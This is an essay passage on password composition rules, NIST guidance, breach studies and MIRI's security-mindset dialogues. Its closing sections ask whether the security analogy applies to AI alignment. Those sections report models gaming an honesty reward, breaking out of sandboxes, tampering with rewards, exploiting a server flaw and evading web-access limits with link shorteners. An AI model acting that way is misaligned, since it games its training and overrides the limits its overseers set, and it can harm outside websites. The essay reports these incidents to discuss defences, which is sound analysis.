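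In *Understanding Password Preferences, Memorability, and Security through a Human-Centered Lens*, Paker, Ozdel and Kasneci (2026) offered fifteen people a choice between a password they had just invented and four machine-made variations on it. The participants kept their own in 79 of 120 cases. After a five-minute break, they were asked to pick each chosen password from a list of five. They recognized 95% of the ones they had invented, but only 50 to 63% of the ones that AI models had suggested. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that better password generators won't remove the problem of remembering passwords.

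### NIST changes its mind, twice

In June 2017, NIST told operators of login systems that they "should not" impose composition rules. It required them to set a minimum of eight characters for passwords that users chose themselves, and to check each new password against a list of common, expected or compromised ones. In July 2025, Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) changed "should not" to "shall not" in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which in NIST's vocabulary made the recommendation a prohibition. The minimum length rose to fifteen characters for passwords used alone and stayed at eight for those used with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Operators still had to check new passwords against the list.

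NIST's *Strength of Passwords* explains the prohibition by citing analyses of breached databases, which showed that the benefit of composition rules was "less significant than initially thought", while the harm to usability and memory was severe. NIST does not claim that the rules have no benefit. Kelley and colleagues showed that leaked data tends to make the rules look more effective than they are, so a disappointing result from that kind of data is fairly convincing.

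NIST's blocklist advice agrees less closely with Tan's results. In its 2025 guideline, NIST requires sites to compare the whole password with the blocklist, not the words inside it, and warns that excessively large lists add little. In Tan's first experiment, whole-password matching barely helped with a list of 96,000 entries and worked only with a list of 555 million. NIST and Tan and colleagues are probably considering different attackers. A site that limits failed logins as NIST requires should stop an online attacker well short of a million guesses, so a shorter list may be enough. Tan and colleagues answer that people reuse passwords on less careful sites, where a thief may steal the password file.

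### Do the rules weaken passwords?

Neither Kelley nor Tan found that composition rules make passwords weaker than a bare eight-character minimum does, although people often say so. In Kelley's study, passwords that had to include four character types were much stronger, though a dictionary check helped. In Tan's study, the four-type passwords were about as strong as those with only the eight-character minimum.

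The claim is right about passwords that a computer picks at random. Only about 46% of all possible strings of eight keyboard characters contain all four types, so an attacker who knows the rule can ignore the rest. The loss is small, about 1.1 bits, and adding one more random character makes up for it several times over.

For passwords that people choose, the claim holds only when the rule is compared with a better alternative, and even then it depends on the attacker. Against a thief with the password file, the four-type rule produced weaker passwords than a sixteen-character minimum in Kelley's experiment and than most of the longer policies in Shay's. Against an attacker limited to a million guesses, it produced stronger passwords than length alone. Tan's huge blocklist is the only case here where adding the rule to an otherwise identical policy clearly weakened passwords, and it weakened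 them against both kinds of attacker.

All these figures are averages over everyone who followed a policy. Someone who would have typed "rainbow" probably gains a little from having to type "Rainbow1!". The user Coral worries about already has a good long phrase. Adding a capital and a digit weakens that phrase little or not at all, but it gives the user more to remember and more reason to give up and type something shorter.

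## Whether the example supports the distinction

Even if composition rules were worse than the experiments suggest, that would not show how the people who impose them think. Coral only guesses in the first dialogue that these people lack the deeper skill, but treats the rules as visible proof of it in the sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*.

In the sequel, Mr. Topaz runs a company that wants to build drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets, and he plans to think about security once a prototype works. Coral considers the project doomed, but Amber can't believe that so many successful people lack a skill Coral has. Coral points to the many websites that accept "Password1!" but refuse "correct horse battery staple". Coral says the people who built those login systems were "blindly imitating impressive-looking mistakes they saw elsewhere", and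 nobody nearby had both the knowledge and the status to tell the chief executive. Because such sites are common, Coral concludes that people with deep security skills must be rare.

### What a rule reveals about its designer

John Maxwell, who had recently taken a computer security course, offered more ordinary explanations for these rules in a comment on MIRI's first dialogue. Checking for digits and symbols is much easier than measuring entropy. The check is aimed at people who would use "password" for their bank account, and they probably don't read xkcd. And programmers usually care more about finishing the feature, and perhaps avoiding blame, than about finding the best policy. So someone with Coral's talent might write the same check when short of time.

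Maxwell also guessed that ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill lie on a continuum. The exam scores in the course had a single peak, whereas an ability that people either have or lack might have produced two. This is weak evidence, because an exam on known flaws and principles may not test the skill Coral means. But Yudkowsky offers no measurements, and relies mainly on Coral's experience and Schneier's suspicion that the mindset is hard to teach.

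Another commenter on the MIRI dialogue, tristanm, thought somebody might defend the character requirements, perhaps with good arguments, but that this wouldn't matter because the example only illustrates a way of thinking. This is a reasonable defense of the first dialogue, where readers can understand the difference between hiding keys and hashing passwords without data about real websites.

The example doesn't work in the sequel, where Coral uses real websites as evidence. Suppose 60% of companies without a deep security thinker impose a password composition rule, and 40% of companies with one do too. Seeing the rule would then multiply the odds that a company has no such person by only 1.5. Coral's conclusion requires a much larger difference, so it matters which organizations impose these rules.

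### Who imposes the strictest rules

In *Where Do Security Policies Come From?* (2010), Florêncio and Herley compared the password policies of 75 websites. They scored each policy by multiplying the minimum password length by the number of bits per character in the smallest character set the policy allowed. A site that accepts six-digit passwords scores 6 × log₂ 10, or 19.9 bits. They acknowledged that the score overstates the strength of real passwords, but it gives a rough measure of how much a site demands of its users.

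| Type of site | Median score |
|---|---|
| .com sites | 19.9 bits |
| Banks and brokerages | 31.0 bits |
| .edu sites | 43.7 bits |
| .gov sites | 47.6 bits |
| Users can go elsewhere | 19.9 bits |
| Users cannot go elsewhere | 41.5 bits |

The sites with the most to lose did not have the strictest rules. Fidelity, which managed $1.4 trillion, accepted six-digit passwords. PayPal accepted eight-digit passwords, although 32,205 phishing sites targeted it in 2009, more than any other site on the list. Facebook had 400 million users and accepted six-digit passwords, while the rules at Ohio State University, which had about 52,000 undergraduates, scored 41.4 bits.

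Florêncio and Herley explain the pattern by what a site loses when its login page annoys people. A shop or a site that sells advertising loses money, so somebody in the company resists strict rules. Students and taxpayers can't switch to another site. USAJobs, the federal recruitment site, fits this explanation poorly, because it required all four character types even though its users could look for work elsewhere. Universities and government sites may also have felt more pressure to follow official guidelines, and a survey of 75 sites can't easily separate that pressure from the lack of competition.

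The survey also covered ten leading computer science departments, which were about as strict as the largest universities. Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, Felten's own university, both required all four character types. Both have security experts, so the rule is poor evidence that an organization has nobody who understands security. Perhaps those experts had no say in the login policy, but then the rule reflects who had authority and is little evidence of how rare the talent is. Florêncio and Herley blame security professionals for the strict policies. They think most organizations have people who demand more security, but only some have anyone strong enough to push back on behalf of users.

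Organizations also get little feedback on whether their rules work. A site that hashes its passwords can't see how strong they are, so it can't check whether hijacked accounts had weaker passwords than the rest. Hashing, Coral's deep solution, therefore makes it harder to discover that a composition rule has little effect. The site often can't tell whether an attacker guessed the password or tricked the user into revealing it, either. In an article for enterprise administrators, Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot report that organizations with stringent composition policies appear to fare no better than those without.

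Twelve years after the first survey, Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan tested 120 popular websites for Princeton University's *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (2022). Of these, 54 still required particular character types, but 71 accepted all 40 common passwords the researchers tried, including "12345678", and another 19 blocked fewer than half. Slashdot's *Why Do So Many Sites Have Bad Password Policies?* reported a larger automated survey by Georgia Tech, which found that three in four of the most popular sites fell below minimum standards and 12% had no length requirement.

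Most of the sites in the Princeton study lacked even the simplest check for bad passwords, which doesn't fit Coral's picture of ordinary paranoids who spend all their time on ever more clever checks. The results better fit Maxwell's complaint that most organizations lack even ordinary paranoia because nobody gets promoted for preventing an attack. One company Maxwell worked for hired expensive consultants after a major breach but never took a basic step that would have stopped the same kind of flaw from recurring.

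Incentives explain fairly well why some sites are lax and why inconvenient rules survive on others. They don't explain why security staff who want stronger passwords require a digit and a symbol instead of requiring a longer password or using a blocklist. Coral may be partly right that they are imitating others, especially since NIST's 2004 guidance gave designers something official to copy. Coral also says the rules impress customers and investors. Princeton University's *Password Policies* lists a similar idea, security theater, among several hypotheses, and calls for researchers to ask administrators about their reasons. The idea is plausible because many people are wrong about what makes a password secure, according to *Common nonsense about password security and the expert layperson knowledge gap*.

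RockYou is the best real example of the mistake Coral describes. The company had stored its users' passwords without hashing them, and thieves took them all. RockYou responded by requiring eight characters of at least two types. But as Florêncio and Herley point out, the theft had exposed a complex ten-character password just as much as "abcdef". Still, one company's poor response cannot show that most sites with such rules have them for the same reason.

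### Blocklists and passkeys

Coral has little respect for checks on bad passwords. In MIRI's sequel, an imaginary project leader impresses investors by promising to reject "over nine thousand common passwords" and showing thirty-six of them on a slide. But NIST requires this kind of check, called a blocklist, and in Tan's experiments well-configured blocklists helped more than composition rules.

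The joke is fair if the list is all the security the project has, and Coral concedes that shallow defenses are often good ideas. But if both a useful blocklist and a nearly useless composition rule count as shallow, the label doesn't help a designer choose between them. Coral's own exercise of writing down neutral facts is more helpful. A composition rule might guarantee that every password contains a digit, but the designer can't infer from that how many guesses an attacker needs. A blocklist guarantees that no account uses any of the listed passwords, so an attacker limited to a few tries per account has to start with less popular ones.

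How much a ban on popular passwords helps depends on how popular the remaining ones are. If the 9,000 most popular were banned, an attacker's best first guess would be the most popular password still allowed, including any that users adopted as replacements. A minimum-strength requirement applies the same idea to passwords that an attacker would reach within millions or billions of guesses. So the simple check Coral mocks and the measurement Coral recommends differ mostly in how far down the attacker's list they reach, which supports Maxwell's continuum.

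Coral's seven hidden keys also resemble a respected method, Shamir's secret sharing, which the commenter niconiconi brought up in response to the MIRI dialogue. It splits an encryption key into shares for different people to guard, so that an attacker has to compromise several of them. Keys on one disk fail together, but seven separate guardians come much closer to being independent. Whether such a measure is sound therefore depends partly on the system around it.

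Randomly generated passwords are a deeper defense than any check because they remove the assumption that people choose well. If a password manager picks each one from 2^50 equally likely possibilities, Coral's belief that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy is true by construction. This still requires a sound random-number generator, which the computer installation in Morris and Thompson's story didn't have. A random password is also no safer than "rainbow" if the user types it into a fake website or a thief's software records the keystrokes.

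In 2017, daozaich sketched a login system that would protect users from fake websites. The user's browser would turn the username, the site's address and the password into a pair of cryptographic keys. The site would store only the public key, and the browser would prove it held the private key without sending it. A fake site would receive nothing it could use. Weak passwords would still be vulnerable, since someone who stole the public keys could test guesses against them.

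Passkeys, which major browsers and phones now support, solve that problem as well. The user's device generates a random key pair for each site, so the user has no password to choose and a thief who copies the site's records has nothing to guess. The device also won't use the key on a site with a different address. Passkeys come closest to a deep solution in Coral's sense, though they add the assumptions that the device and any account that backs up its keys are secure. A site that also lets users log in with an old password, or reset their access by email, is only as safe as that alternative.

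In 2017, the commenter daozaich considered password login "cryptographically solved" and was depressed that nobody used a proper solution. Daozaich blamed a failure to coordinate. Browser makers and websites would have had to adopt a new system together, but web developers wanted to design their own login forms, and companies that sold website certificates wanted to stay in business. On this account, the deeper idea already existed, and its lack of use wasn't due to a shortage of people able to think of it.

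### Whether the lesson carries over to AI

Late in MIRI's sequel, Coral suggests that the first dialogue's point about optimization pressure might apply to any complex system that must stay reliable under it. If so, AI alignment would resemble computer security.

Critics of this comparison say that security is unusually hard because attackers adapt. A filter that stops 99% of new attacks may soon stop almost none. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time wouldn't decay like this, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat it. The critics accept that users may try to trick a finished chatbot, but regard instilling good values as a different problem. They also note that machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a cryptographic system. Engineers can swap neighboring layers of some networks, or double a model's size, and the model usually still works.

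Defenders of the comparison reply that training is a search for whatever scores well, and that a search can find flaws in the scoring without ill will. They add that if training does produce an AI with harmful goals, its makers will have a real adversary. Both sides would prefer never to build such a system, but they disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce one and how much a small failure rate matters if it does.

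*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) provides some evidence for each side. In February 2026, Anthropic was training a model called Mythos Preview by rewarding its performance on tasks. One reward was supposed to encourage honesty, but the model kept earning it by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats, and Anthropic discarded three days of training. Like a user who turns "rainbow" into "rA1nbow!", the model met the requirement in a way its designers didn't want, and no attacker was involved.

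Anthropic then deliberately trained another model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before that training, and several of the company's released models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment supports the defenders' point that optimization can exploit flaws without an adversary. But Anthropic attributes much of its released models' better behavior to an admittedly imperfect effort to remove such tasks from training. This suggests that partial measures can help considerably.

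This kind of evidence bears more directly on AI than any example about passwords. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on vague theoretical arguments and long analogies. They have a stake in the dispute, since they report that critics say their work will destroy the world. Still, an analogy with computer security can only suggest where an AI system might fail, and researchers have to test whether it does.

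In October 2026, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The change illustrates both the appeal of Coral's approach and its limits, although the company didn't describe it in those terms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behavior by its model Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic cut the access even though it judged the real-world impact minimal.

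Blocking link-shortening services would have closed one route but left Claude free to find others. With web access cut off, the safety of outside websites no longer depends on Claude respecting every restriction during a test, or on a monitor stopping it in time. In Coral's terms, this removes an assumption from the safety-story.

It also relies more heavily on the assumption that the connection is closed. Earlier that year, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests because a misconfiguration had left the connection open, although their instructions said they had no internet access. OpenAI's models had escaped from a properly sealed sandbox through an unknown flaw. Anthropic concluded in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defense where it needed several. It added real-time monitoring, and it now advises testers to write "You should not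 access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

Hashing takes very little away from a login system, because the system never needed to keep the passwords. An AI agent without web access, however, is much less useful, and Anthropic can't test how Claude behaves on live sites. According to a summary on the PyTorchKR forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic will keep access off only until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but people give Claude ambiguous tasks every day. For ordinary use, Anthropic therefore still relies on alignment training, classifiers and other layers of defense.
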